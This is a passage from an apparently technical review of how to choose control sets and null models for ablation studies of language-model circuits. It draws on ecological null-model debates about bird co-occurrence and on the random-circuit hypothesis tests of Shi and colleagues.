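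In a circuit study, the pool from which controls are drawn serves as the background list. Li and Subramani ran one experiment on features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers that are mostly zero. Of the 425,984 features, only 10,700 to 31,100 responded to the relevant change in any one prompt. Controls drawn from the full list would have been mostly inactive, so the pool contained only features that had responded on at least one of the 1,000 examples. Even this pool may favour the circuit, because a feature had to rank in the top 10% on at least half of the examples to enter the circuit, while a control feature could be inactive on nearly all of them.

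### Matching on component type

For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, Li and Subramani draw a control set at random from the components outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. If acc(M, S) is the accuracy of model M with the set S ablated, C is the circuit, R is the control set and ∅ is the empty set, then

necessity(M, C) = [acc(M, R) − acc(M, C)] / acc(M, ∅)

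Matching on type matters because a circuit's mix of components can differ greatly from the whole model's. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components (28 of 700). The paper's summary puts them at up to 41% of a circuit, but its breakdown by task gives 49% for the addition circuit (28 of 57 components). A random set of 57 would contain only two or three MLP blocks, so comparing the circuit with such sets would mostly show that removing MLP blocks is harmful. Matching the count within each type also matches the number of weights, because all heads in a standard transformer have the same shape, and so do all MLP blocks.

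But 28 is every MLP block in the model, which leaves none for a control set. The reported sizes and compositions imply that, at the paper's main settings, all 30 of the head-and-block circuits found with one of the paper's two search methods contained more than half of the model's MLP blocks, so no control set outside such a circuit can match it on type. The paper does not explain how it drew these controls. If it replaced the missing blocks with extra heads, or used smaller sets, the controls removed much less of the network than the circuits did, and the necessity scores are probably too high. The neuron-level circuits don't have this problem, since even the largest at these settings contains only about 12,000 of its model's 350,000 neurons.

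### Matching on layer

Removing the same number and type of components can do very different amounts of damage at different depths. One model that Borobia and colleagues studied, Falcon-H1-0.5B, has 36 layers, each with an attention path and a state-space path (a recurrent alternative to attention). They removed one type of path from a third of the layers at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The intact model scored 56.8%.

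| Layers affected | Accuracy without state-space paths | Accuracy without attention paths |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 | 25.5% | 27.8% |
| Middle 12 | 45.4% | 44.1% |
| Last 12 | 53.8% | 55.3% |

A target set in the first 12 layers would look highly necessary compared with controls from the whole network, even if it were typical of early layers. The effect of depth also varies by task. On a small sample of mathematical word problems, removing attention from the middle layers reduced accuracy to zero, while removing it from the early layers reduced it to 4%. Researchers therefore can't correct for depth by applying one model-wide factor to every result.

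Roll and colleagues found that lesions beyond about 70% of the way through their models had almost no effect on symptoms. Controls drawn evenly from all layers would take nearly a third of their components from this region, which would dilute the controls' effect just as undetected genes dilute a background list. For their main comparison, between attention and MLP matrices, Roll and colleagues matched the lesions on model, layer and severity.

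Sometimes a single layer determines the result. Borobia and colleagues also studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 24 layers, six of them with full attention. Removing those six raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss, so lower is better) from 7.6 to 625. They also removed six random layers in each of five draws. Four of the draws averaged 350, so removing the full-attention layers was nearly twice as harmful. The fifth draw included the first layer and reached 204,370, which raised the average over all five to 41,154. That average is 66 times as high as the 625 from removing the full-attention layers, and it makes those layers look unusually dispensable.

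The first layer is not an attention layer, so the target set could not have included it, but a random six of the 24 layers will include it a quarter of the time. There was a 24% chance (0.75^5) that all five draws would miss it, and the study would then probably have reached the opposite conclusion. Borobia and colleagues report the outlier and advise caution. Averaging the loss instead of the perplexity would have reduced the 66-fold difference to twofold at most, but the control sets would still have been mismatched. It is better to exclude the first layer from the pool and report its effect separately.

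### How matching uses up the pool

Each added constraint leaves fewer possible control sets. Suppose the target set is k heads in a layer of 12, and the controls must come from the layer's other heads. The number of possible control sets is then the number of ways to choose k heads from the remaining 12 − k.

| Heads in the target set | Possible control sets | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
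| 1 | 11 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 84 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 or more | 0 | none |

Even the 84 control sets for three heads provide less information than 84 independent sets would, because they all reuse the same nine heads. Each head appears in 28 of the 84 sets, so one important head outside the target set can raise the damage in a third of the controls.

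Relaxing the layer constraint slightly allows many more control sets. If the three heads are in a middle layer of GPT-2 small and the controls can also come from the layers directly above and below, the pool grows to 33 heads and the number of control sets to 5,456. With no layer constraint, there are 457,310. Exact layer matching is easier when the targets are spread across layers. For example, one head in each of three layers leaves 11³ = 1,331 control sets. An MLP block can never be matched exactly on both type and layer, because each layer has only one.

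### Which constraints to add first

Control sets should first be limited to components that are active on the task's prompts and that the target set could in principle have included. Each control set should then have the same number of components of each type as the target set, which also equalises the number of weights. Layers are matched next, first within a band of neighbouring layers and then exactly if enough control sets remain. The magnitude of the removed activation is better used to check the finished controls than to constrain their selection, since a large output may be part of what makes the circuit effective.

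Recording the result after each matching step shows which property explains the damage. In the earlier example, ablating five heads lowered accuracy by 20 points and ablating random heads lowered it by 4, a gap of 16. If ablating control heads from the same layers lowered it by 15 points, the gap would shrink to 5, and most of the original difference would be due to depth. Reporting only the first comparison would greatly overstate how unusual the five heads are within their layers.

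When no exact match exists, a researcher can split the target set and test only the part that has matching controls, or split MLP blocks into neurons. The researcher can also let the controls overlap with the target set. This makes more control sets available, but it narrows the gap between the effects of ablating the target set and ablating the controls, because some controls then contain components under test.

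Regression is an alternative to matching. *Length Bias Correction in Gene Ontology Enrichment Analysis Using Logistic Regression* (Mi, Di and colleagues, 2012) corrects for gene length by adding it to a regression model as a covariate. A circuit researcher could ablate several hundred random sets of varied composition and depth, fit a model that predicts the damage from those properties, and check whether the target set does more damage than predicted. The prediction is trustworthy only if some of the random sets resemble the target set.

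Whichever option the researcher chooses, the report should state which constraint failed, how many control sets were available, how the controls still differ from the target set, and which way that difference probably biases the result. For the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B, a matched test could cover the 29 heads but not the 28 MLP blocks, so it could support a claim only about the heads.

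## Deciding how much structure the baseline keeps

Control sets can be matched too closely to the target set. If the controls share the property that makes a circuit work, ablating them does as much damage as ablating the circuit, and a true claim fails the test. Ecologists studying birds on islands have argued since 1979 about how much of the real data a null model should keep, and the errors each side found in the other's work can also occur in circuit studies.

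### Birds that never share an island

In 1975 the ecologist Jared Diamond published a study of birds on New Guinea and nearby islands, especially the Bismarck Archipelago. Zhang (2020) describes the study and the argument that followed in *The use and limitations of null-model-based hypothesis testing*. Diamond noticed that some pairs of similar species never lived on the same island. For example, Mackinlay's cuckoo-dove and the bar-tailed cuckoo-dove have overlapping ranges, but no island in the archipelago has both. Diamond called this a checkerboard distribution, because the two species alternate across the islands like black and white squares, and suggested that competition for limited resources caused it.

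Connor and Simberloff replied in 1979 that chance might explain such patterns equally well. The archipelago has at least 147 species of land birds, which makes more than 10,000 pairs, and some pairs would never meet even if every species had settled independently. To find out how many to expect, Connor and Simberloff wrote island data as a table with a row for each species and a column for each island, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. They then shuffled the table repeatedly under three constraints:

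- each island keeps its observed number of species (the column total);
- each species keeps its observed number of islands (the row total);
- each species can occupy only islands whose number of species lies within the range where it really occurs.

Gotelli (2000) recounts in *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns* that many real tables resembled the shuffled ones. Connor and Simberloff concluded that nobody could infer competition from these patterns.

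### What fixed totals allow and forbid

A small table from Zhang shows how strong these constraints are.

| Species | Island A | Island B | Island C | Island D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Species a and c never share an island, so the table contains one checkerboard pair. Without constraints, there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to fill the 12 cells. Keeping the row totals leaves 6³ = 216, because each species can choose its two islands in six ways. Keeping the column totals as well leaves 15.

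Islands A and D each lack one of the three species. In three of the 15 tables, they lack the same species, which lives on B and C while the other two live on A and D. Those tables have two checkerboard pairs. In the other 12, A and D lack different species, and there is one checkerboard pair. The observed table has one pair, the minimum. Even two pairs, the maximum, would give a p-value of 3/15 = 0.2, so no arrangement of the birds with these totals could produce a significant number of checkerboard pairs. If the shuffle keeps only the row totals, 126 of the 216 tables have no checkerboard pair, and two pairs would give a p-value of 18/216 = 0.08.

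In a large table, a computer samples the possibilities by making small swaps. Species a lives on island A but not B, and species c lives on B but not A. Swapping their islands keeps every total the same, but the table now has two checkerboard pairs. Thousands of these swaps produce a well-shuffled table.

The third constraint is even stricter. Species b occurs only on islands with two species, so it has to stay on A and D. That leaves one place on each of the four islands for a or c, so a and c never share an island in any of the six remaining tables. If competition had actually separated a and c, their separation would look inevitable under this null model.

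### Competition inside the constraints

Diamond and Gilpin made a general version of this objection in 1982. A species may live on only five islands because its rivals occupy the others. Fixing its total at five then builds an effect of competition into every shuffled table. They likewise objected to the third constraint, because competition may determine whether a species lives on islands with many other species or few.

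They also objected to the choice of species. Competition is most likely within a guild, a group of similar species that use the same resources. Connor and Simberloff had counted pairs across whole faunas, so any effect on a few competing pairs was diluted by thousands of pairs with no reason to compete.

*Research frontiers in null model analysis* (Gotelli, 2001) describes two opposite errors that ecologists had named during the dispute. The Narcissus effect occurs when a test misses a real pattern because the null model already contains it. The Jack Horner effect occurs when a test finds a pattern in random data because the null model leaves out something ordinary. Gotelli also restates a principle both sides could accept, that a null model should be random only with respect to the mechanism under test. It can keep any other structure that the data and the biology justify. For the birds,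 this means keeping the differences between common and rare species and between islands with many and few species, while removing the species' influence on one another.

A species may have a low row total because it flies badly, because its competitors exclude it, or both, and the table doesn't show which. The principle is right, but applying it requires knowledge from outside the data.

### Nine ways to shuffle a table

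Gotelli's 2000 study measured how often different null models make each error. It compared nine shuffling algorithms, one for each combination of three ways to treat species totals and three ways to treat island totals. An algorithm can keep the totals exactly, match them on average by making placement probabilities proportional to them, or ignore them and treat all species or islands as equally likely.

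Gotelli combined the algorithms with four indices. One counts checkerboard pairs, and another counts the distinct combinations of species found on islands. The third, the C score, takes each pair of species, multiplies the number of islands that only the first occupies by the number that only the second occupies, and averages the products over all pairs. In Zhang's table the products are 4, 1 and 1, so the C score is 2. The fourth, the variance ratio, depends only on the row and column totals. It can't be used with the algorithm that fixes both, because every shuffled table would have the observed value.

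To measure false positives, Gotelli generated random tables with the dimensions of a real one, which records 17 species of finch on 19 West Indian islands. Each test allowed 5% in each tail, so a sound method should reject the null for about 10% of random tables. The rates for the C score were:

| | Islands equally likely | Islands proportional | Island totals fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species equally likely | 76% | 73% | 77% |
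| Species proportional | 73% | 56% | 76% |
| Species totals fixed | 8% | 27% | 10% |

Fixing the species totals accounted for most of the difference in false-positive rates. The count of checkerboard pairs showed a similar pattern, with rates of 7% to 16% when the algorithm fixed the species totals and 72% to 91% when it didn't. The paper's abstract describes all three algorithms in the bottom row as invulnerable to false positives, but the 27% in that row is nearly three times the expected rate.

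These rates depend on what counts as a random table. Gotelli used four recipes. Three kept the real species totals, and the fourth scattered the birds across the whole table, as the loosest algorithm does. That algorithm should reject about 10% of the tables made by its own recipe, so to reach 76% overall it must have rejected about 98% of the others. It was detecting that some finches are more common than others, which isn't evidence of competition.

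Gotelli measured how much noise each test could tolerate before it missed a real pattern, not how often it missed one. Gotelli started with an artificial table from Diamond and Gilpin, with 20 species and 20 sites, in which 100 of the 190 species pairs never shared a site, then scrambled it step by step and repeated the tests at each stage. With species and site totals both fixed, the C score stayed significant until about half of the cells had changed. The counts of checkerboard pairs and species combinations often lost significance almost immediately, since one changed cell can destroy a perfect checkerboard. Fixed totals therefore don't prevent a good index from detecting a strong pattern in how species are arranged. However, the experiment doesn't answer Diamond and Gilpin's main objection, because it didn't simulate competition that changes the totals.

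Loosening the null can make a pattern look stronger, but it can also reverse it. The real finches had a C score of 3.79. The loosest algorithm gave an average of 7.21, so the finches seemed to share islands more than chance would predict. With both totals fixed, the average was 2.75, and they seemed to share islands less than chance would predict (p < 0.001). The number of checkerboard pairs, 91, was significantly above the loosest algorithm's average of 71, but not significantly above the average of 89 with both totals fixed.

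The choice of null can also change the conclusions of a whole field. *Statistical challenges in null model analysis* (Gotelli and Ulrich, 2012) discusses nestedness, a pattern in which the species on islands with fewer species are a subset of those on islands with more. Most published tables of species by island look nested against a null with no constraints, but only about 10% do when the null fixes both the row and column totals. Gotelli and Ulrich prefer strict nulls and accept that they will miss some real effects, partly because ecologists usually have only observations and can't run controlled experiments. That reason is weaker for circuits, because researchers can run as many further ablations as their compute allows.

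### The renewed dispute over which pairs to compare

Later studies narrowed the pool of species pairs. In *Pairwise co-existence of Bismarck and Solomon landbird species*, Sanderson, Diamond and Pimm (2009) found that pairs from the same genus were more likely than other pairs to be "unusually negative" in both archipelagos, meaning that they shared fewer islands than expected.

Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013), in *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions*, accepted the criticism about dilution and looked for competition only within genera and guilds, which contain about 1% of all pairs. They also considered geography, so two species that live at opposite ends of an archipelago don't count as a checkerboard just because they never meet. They defined a true checkerboard as a pair that never shares an island, shares at least one group of islands, and has ranges that overlap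 more than expected if the two species had settled independently.

In the Bismarck Archipelago, 27 of the 102 same-genus pairs never shared an island, but 17 of these had ranges that didn't overlap. Of the other ten, two overlapped more than expected, but neither significantly, even at a lenient threshold of 20%. The test had an estimated 54% chance of detecting a single true checkerboard and a 75% chance of detecting at least one if there were three, so Connor and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed one or two.

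They also concluded that related and unrelated pairs follow the same pattern, though their own counts leave some room for doubt. Among pairs whose ranges overlap, 9.8% of same-genus pairs in the Bismarcks never shared an island (10 of 102), compared with 4.5% of other pairs (500 of 11,073). These raw rates aren't adjusted for how widespread each species is, and ten pairs are few, but the difference is in the same direction as the 2009 result.

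Diamond, Pimm and Sanderson (2015) responded that the analysis should have used each species' whole range instead of treating each archipelago separately. They also wanted it to include maps and records of vagrants, birds whose presence shows that a species can reach an island where it has no established population. Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2015), in *The Checkered History of Checkerboard Distributions: Reply*, answered that vagrants may fail to settle for many other reasons, such as predators or a lack of suitable habitat. They added that the two cuckoo-doves never share an island, but that their ranges don't overlap significantly more than expected. They doubted that using whole ranges would change this, but neither side had done the calculation.

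Even a perfect null model would not fully resolve the role of competition. Zhang points out that similar species also tend to disperse in similar ways, which brings them to the same islands and can offset the separation that competition causes. A table can therefore match the null despite strong competition, and a table that differs from it may reflect habitat, predators or disease.

### Baselines that are too loose or too tight for a circuit

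For a circuit, the principle means the baseline should remove the circuit's claimed role in the task and keep everything else that affects how much damage an ablation does. If the control sets aren't matched to the circuit on size, component type and layer, the comparison attributes damage to the circuit that ablating any set of the same kind would cause. This is the Jack Horner effect, and it resembles how the loosest shuffle responds to common and rare finches.

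Matching on attribution scores causes the opposite error. An attribution score estimates, often from gradients, how much a component affects the model's performance on a task. Suppose a researcher tests five heads and chooses controls with the same scores on the same task. If the scores are accurate, ablating the controls will do as much damage as ablating the target set, however important the target set is. If the scores are inaccurate, the comparison mostly measures their errors. The controls will probably also include parts of the real mechanism that the proposed circuit left out. The matching largely determines the result in advance, much as fixing both totals does when testing the variance ratio.

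Whether controls should match the tested heads' attention patterns, which show the tokens a head reads from, depends on the claim. Suppose the claim is that five heads copy a word from earlier in the prompt, as in Huang's task. A head has to read from the word to copy it, so other heads that read from it on the same prompts may well be copying it too, and using them as controls would hide the effect. A narrower claim would be that, of all the heads that read from the word, these five are the ones that pass its identity to the output. Testing that claim requires controls matched on attention, because it is about what the heads do with the word after reading it.

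### Telling a nuisance from part of the mechanism

Two questions help to classify a property:

1. If the claim were false, could the target set still have this property and do extra damage because of it?
2. Is the property part of how the claim says the target set performs the task, or an estimate of the effect itself?

If a property affects how much damage an ablation does but isn't part of the claim about the circuit, it is a nuisance and the controls should share it. If it is part of the claim and doesn't otherwise affect the damage, the controls should be free to differ. Layer is usually a nuisance, because removing early components does a lot of damage whatever their function, and few claims say that a head works because it is in layer 2. Controls shouldn't be matched on an attribution score for the task under study, because that score is an estimate of the effect being measured.

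It is hard to decide whether the baseline should keep the size of a head's output. Removing a large output may disrupt later components regardless of the information it carries, but a head may also produce a large output because it is doing the task. The row totals in the bird tables had the same ambiguity.

To avoid hiding the effect being tested, researchers can match controls on a property measured where the claimed mechanism isn't at work. In one of Gotelli's methods for generating random tables, the chance that a bird settled on an island depended not on the island's observed number of species but on its area, which competition between birds can't change. Similarly, a researcher can measure each head's output on text that doesn't involve the task and choose control heads with similar output on that text. A head whose output is large only on the task's prompts then keeps its advantage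 over the controls.

Suppose that ablating the five target heads lowers accuracy by 20 points.

| Controls | Average drop | Gap from target set |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 4 points | 16 points |
| Same output size on unrelated text | 9 points | 11 points |
| Same output size on the task's prompts | 16 points | 4 points |

The gap loses its first 5 points because the target heads have large outputs in general. The next 7 points lost could come from general disruption or from the mechanism itself. The researcher can use the 11-point gap as the main result and report the 4-point gap as a cautious alternative.

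This solution fails if the task occurs throughout ordinary text. Language models copy earlier words all the time, so a copying head may have a large output on almost any passage. The researcher would need text with nothing to copy, such as passages without repeated words. If no suitable text exists, the researcher should report the two gaps as a range, because the data can't show how much of the difference comes from the mechanism.

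### Testing one claim against several nulls

Gotelli recommends comparing the results of several null models to see which assumption a finding depends on. But researchers may pick the null that gives the answer they want. They can avoid most of this risk by choosing the main null before running the ablations and reporting the others whatever the results.

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used a series of nulls on a large scale, though it didn't ablate anything. It studied scGPT and Geneformer, two models that are trained on gene activity in single cells and represent each gene as a vector. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how these vectors are arranged, such as whether genes that regulate one another lie close together.

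The weakest null shuffled the entries of the vectors. Others shuffled the labels that mark which genes regulate which, or rewired the graph that links each gene to its nearest neighbours while keeping the number of links per gene. A stricter null shuffled the labels only among pairs of genes with similar numbers of links and similar coexpression (the tendency to be active in the same cells). The final audit required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every null.

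| Stage | Hypotheses remaining |
|---|---|
| Tested | 141 |
| At least directionally positive | about 40 |
| Passed their main null | about 27 |
| Passed the final audit | fewer than 15 |

The paper doesn't count the survivors of each null, and it breaks down the final audit by tissue instead of by hypothesis, which makes the last figure hard to check. The choice of null greatly affected individual results. The arrangement of genes contained significantly more loops than shuffled vectors did in 11 of scGPT's 12 layers for lung tissue, and in all 12 for the other two datasets. None of the 24 tests against rewired graphs was significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours, but the result fits the opposite conclusion better, because the rewired graphs had different neighbours and the real ones still didn't have significantly more loops.

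In another result, one distance measure identified regulatory pairs slightly better than straight-line distance. The improvement was 0.017 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. Against the coexpression-matched null, it shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets. Kendiukhov treats coexpression as a confounder, and genes can be active together without regulating each other. But regulation also causes coexpression, so this null may have removed part of the effect under study. The answer to both questions in the rule is yes here, as it is for a head's output size.

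The final audit has the same weakness, because a single over-matched null can make a true hypothesis fail. Passing the audit is strong evidence that none of these nulls explains the result, but a failure means little until the researcher knows which null caused it and whether that null kept part of the mechanism.

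## Comparing a circuit with random circuits

A circuit's edges form routes from the prompt to the model's output. A random set of edges often contains no complete route, so it can be a poor control even when it is the same size as the circuit. In 2024, Shi and colleagues built random circuits out of complete routes and compared the circuit with them in a formal hypothesis test. An earlier team had reported a faithfulness score of 0.2 for a circuit in GPT-2 small, which is hard to interpret without knowing how other circuits score.

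They tested six circuits:

- Two synthetic circuits belong to transformers compiled from short programs. One program reverses a sequence and the other calculates what proportion of the tokens are an x. The programs determine the true circuits.
- The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
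- The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- The greater-than circuit picks a possible end year in the war example.

The IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits are in much smaller transformers, which have two and four layers respectively and no MLP blocks.

### Building a random circuit from paths

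Shi and colleagues built each random circuit as follows:

1. Start with no edges.
2. Take a random walk through the model's graph from the input to the output, and add every edge along the way.
3. Repeat until the circuit has at least k edges, where k can be the size of the candidate circuit or any other number.

Complete paths from input to output matter most in a sufficiency test, which ablates everything outside the circuit. Without one, no information about the prompt can reach the output. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges, counting one for each pair of connected units. A random 2% of them contains 0.34 complete paths on average, so at least about two thirds of such sets contain none. A candidate circuit may therefore beat random sets only because its edges form a complete path.

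Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) saw the same effect in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, which proposed the greater-than circuit. They tried other circuits of similar size and location, and performance was very low when a circuit shared no attention heads, or no MLP blocks, with the original. Once at least one of the original paths was intact, each additional shared component improved performance.

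Path sampling doesn't match the random circuits to the candidate on component type or layer. If each step of the walk is equally likely to follow any outgoing edge, half of the walks through GPT-2 small visit the last MLP block, but only 1 in 145 visits the first. The random circuits would then lie mostly in late layers, where ablation tends to do less damage, which would favour the candidate in a necessity test.

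### Null hypotheses for keeping and removing a circuit

Let C* be the candidate circuit, R a random circuit, and M∖C the model M with circuit C removed. F measures the average squared difference in score from the full model, so lower values mean greater faithfulness. The null hypothesis for sufficiency is

P[ F(M, C*) < F(M, R) ] < q*

In words, the candidate is more faithful than a random circuit in fewer than a share q* of draws. For necessity, the null hypothesis is

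P[ F(M, M∖C*) > F(M, M∖R) ] ≤ q*

This means that in at most a fraction q* of draws, removing the candidate changes the model's scores more than removing a random circuit does. Shi and colleagues call this property partial necessity, because removing the candidate only has to do more damage than removing most random circuits. The model may still perform the task to some extent without the candidate.

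Both nulls are competitive, and the researcher determines how hard they are to reject by choosing q* and the size of the random circuits. Shi and colleagues set q* to 0.9.

### Counting wins with a binomial test

They drew 100 random circuits for each test and counted how many the candidate beat. If the candidate had exactly a 0.9 chance of beating each random circuit, the number of wins would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 90. The p-value is the probability of at least the observed number of wins under that distribution.

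| Wins out of 100 | p-value |
|---|---|
| 94 | 0.117 |
| 95 | 0.058 |
| 96 | 0.024 |
| 97 | 0.008 |

At the 5% level, the candidate therefore needs at least 96 wins. Here 4% of the random circuits did as well as the candidate, so the p-value of 0.024 is not that share. The p-values in earlier examples, by contrast, estimate how often a random set does at least as much damage as the target set.

Candidates that are only slightly better than required often fail the test. A candidate that truly beats 95% of random circuits has a 44% chance of winning the 96 or more comparisons needed to pass, while one that beats 99% will almost certainly pass. With 1,000 random circuits, a candidate would need to win only about 92% of the comparisons.

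Wins also don't show how large the differences are, so researchers should report the gap in faithfulness along with the count.

### Drawing from outside the circuit or from the whole model

To test partial necessity, Shi and colleagues drew random circuits from two pools. Comparing the candidate with circuits drawn from outside it shows whether its edges matter more than the rest of the model's edges. Comparing it with circuits drawn from the whole model shows whether it is unusual among all circuits of its size, but those circuits may include some of the candidate's edges.

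Suppose the target set is five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The probability that five heads drawn at random include none of them is

(139 × 138 × 137 × 136 × 135) / (144 × 143 × 142 × 141 × 140) = 0.84

About 16% of the control sets contain at least one target head, which can decide the result. If the five heads work as a chain, each one is essential, and removing any one may do as much damage as removing all five. The target set then clearly beats only the 84% of controls that don't overlap with it, so it will probably fail a test that requires it to beat more than 90% of controls. The problem grows with the size of the set: 96% of random sets of 20 heads overlap with a target set of 20.

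Overlap matters much less in a sufficiency test, where a random circuit benefits fully only if it contains the whole candidate. Shi and colleagues suggest allowing for this by lowering q* to at most 1 − η, where η is the share of random circuits that contain the candidate. In a necessity test, the same reasoning applies to every control set that shares an essential part with the target, which would give a q* of about 0.84 for the five heads.

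Shi and colleagues draw edges rather than components, so a random path from the outside pool shares no edges with the circuit but can still run through its heads along different connections.

### Results for the six circuits

Before the comparisons with random circuits, Shi and colleagues applied three stricter tests. A circuit passes these if the data don't refute the ideal.

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points either way.
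- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the model's scores should have no statistical relationship with the intact model's scores.
- Minimality: the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges.

| Circuit | Prompts where it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (both) | identical scores | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
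| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |

The synthetic circuits show that a circuit can pass all three tests. The failures on equivalence are harder to interpret, because the test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass. The passes also call for caution, because Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real violations, and the induction dataset has only 40 sequences.

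In the sufficiency test, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges. Even a very large random circuit will probably lack some part of a candidate circuit that has many parts, which makes the 90% result less surprising. For example, a random 90% of GPT-2 small's heads includes every head of a five-head circuit 60% of the time, but every head of a 20-head circuit only 11% of the time.

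If a candidate circuit alone accounts for the model's behavior on a task, a random circuit should match it only by containing it. Shi and colleagues therefore compared each candidate's advantage over random circuits of increasing size with the chance that a random circuit of that size contained it. As the random circuits grew, the advantage shrank roughly as that chance rose. The induction and docstring circuits had similar advantages but different chances of being contained in a random circuit, and Shi and colleagues judged the induction circuit closer to the ideal of a circuit that alone accounts for the behavior.

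All these comparisons depend on how researchers count edges. In a note with *Circuitry*, its software for the tests, Blei Lab explains that it rewrote the code and changed which edges count between the workshop and final versions of the paper. Some results changed, but the lab considers the main message unaffected.

All four discovered circuits passed the partial necessity test when compared with random circuits of the same size from outside the circuit being tested. When compared with random circuits from the whole model, the induction, IOI and greater-than circuits still passed, but the docstring circuit failed. The docstring circuit's edges therefore matter more than the model's other edges, but the test didn't show that removing the circuit does more damage than removing 90% of random circuits of its size.

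Overlap could explain this difference, because a random circuit in a small model can easily include some of the candidate's important edges. But the induction circuit passed in an even smaller model, so model size alone doesn't explain the failure. Recording how many edges each random circuit shares with the candidate would help test the overlap explanation. If only the random circuits with a large overlap did as much damage as the candidate, the failure would not be evidence against the docstring circuit.

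### When removing everything does less harm

Shi and colleagues increased the size of the random circuits in the necessity test. When the replacement activations came from altered prompts, knocking out the whole model surprisingly changed the scores for the IOI and greater-than tasks less than knocking out the candidate circuit alone. Under zero ablation, the candidate's advantage shrank steadily as the random circuits grew, as expected.

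This probably happens because altered prompts replace information rather than only deleting it. In the IOI task, the score is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", and the altered prompt contains three different names. If every activation comes from that prompt, the model behaves as it normally would on a sentence that mentions neither Mary nor John, so its preference between them should be close to zero on average. If only the circuit's activations come from the altered prompt, the rest of the model still processes the original sentence and may favour "John".

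Suppose the intact model's score is 3. Replacing everything reduces it to 0, a squared difference of 9. If replacing only the circuit reduces it to −1, the squared difference is 16, so replacing the circuit counts as more damaging than replacing everything.

Hanna and colleagues scored a model on the greater-than task by subtracting the probability of impossible end years from the probability of possible ones. The intact model scored 81.7%. When they gave the circuit's components altered prompts, with the last two digits of the start year changed to 01, the score fell to −36.6%. A model that spread its probability evenly over all two-digit years would average about zero, so the replacement not only deleted the start year but also misled the model, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

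Shi and colleagues also considered the explanation that every edge in a circuit is essential, so removing any random circuit that contains a few of them does similar damage. That could explain why the candidate's advantage stayed constant as the random circuits grew, but not why removing the whole model did less harm. They also found that about half of the greater-than circuit's edges are dispensable, which counts against this explanation. They concluded that knockout results alone are not enough to judge a circuit, particularly with altered prompts.

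The problem also affects tests other than necessity tests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* argues that the choice of ablation partly determines which task a circuit has to perform, because altered prompts preserve whatever they share with the originals. Researchers who use altered prompts should also report the score with everything ablated. If ablating only the circuit pushes the score past that baseline, some of the damage comes from spoofing, where the ablation gives the model misleading information. Zero ablation is a useful second check, although it can also cause a lot of spoofing.

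### A baseline for single edges

The minimality test needs a different baseline, because it concerns the edges inside the circuit. For each edge e, Shi and colleagues measured the average change in the circuit's score when they removed it:

δ(e, C) = average over examples of | s(C(x), y) − s(C without e (x), y) |

To judge whether a change is large, they needed to know what removing an irrelevant edge would do, so they added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and measured the change. They repeated this 10,000 times for the IOI and greater-than circuits and 1,000 times for the others.

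The null hypothesis is that the circuit's edge has a larger effect when removed than more than 90% of the added edges do. Rejecting it means that the edge is unnecessary, which counts against the circuit. Because the test covers every edge in the circuit, Shi and colleagues divided the 5% significance level by the number of edges.

The 90% requirement is strict. With 10,000 added edges, the test is precise enough to label an edge "unnecessary" even if its effect is larger than that of 88% of the added edges. The method also assumes the added paths are irrelevant. If the original circuit is missing something important, some random paths may supply it, which raises the baseline and makes the circuit's own edges look less necessary.

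A baseline very close to zero causes the opposite problem, and the paper's results for the docstring circuit may be an example. The main text calls the circuit minimal, but adds that the effects of the added edges were all about zero and that removing a few of the circuit's edges would not affect faithfulness. The appendix, however, says the circuit failed the minimality test because fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the baseline.

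Removing edges cumulatively is a more direct check. Shi and colleagues did this starting with the edges that had the smallest effects. Faithfulness stayed about the same after they had removed around half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's. Cumulative removal can also reveal backup edges, which look unnecessary in tests that remove one edge at a time.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) avoids the need for a random baseline by testing every subset of a circuit's edges. It trains models further to shrink their circuits, then tests all 5,952 subsets in 19 of the smallest circuits. Edges in these circuits interacted with a median of 7.4 other edges, so testing them one at a time would have missed a great deal. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces the statistical test with provable guarantees of different strengths. A quasi-minimal circuit has at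 least one component whose removal makes the circuit unfaithful, while in a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component does so. Even local minimality doesn't rule out a smaller faithful circuit reachable only by removing several components together.

### Random circuits in later studies

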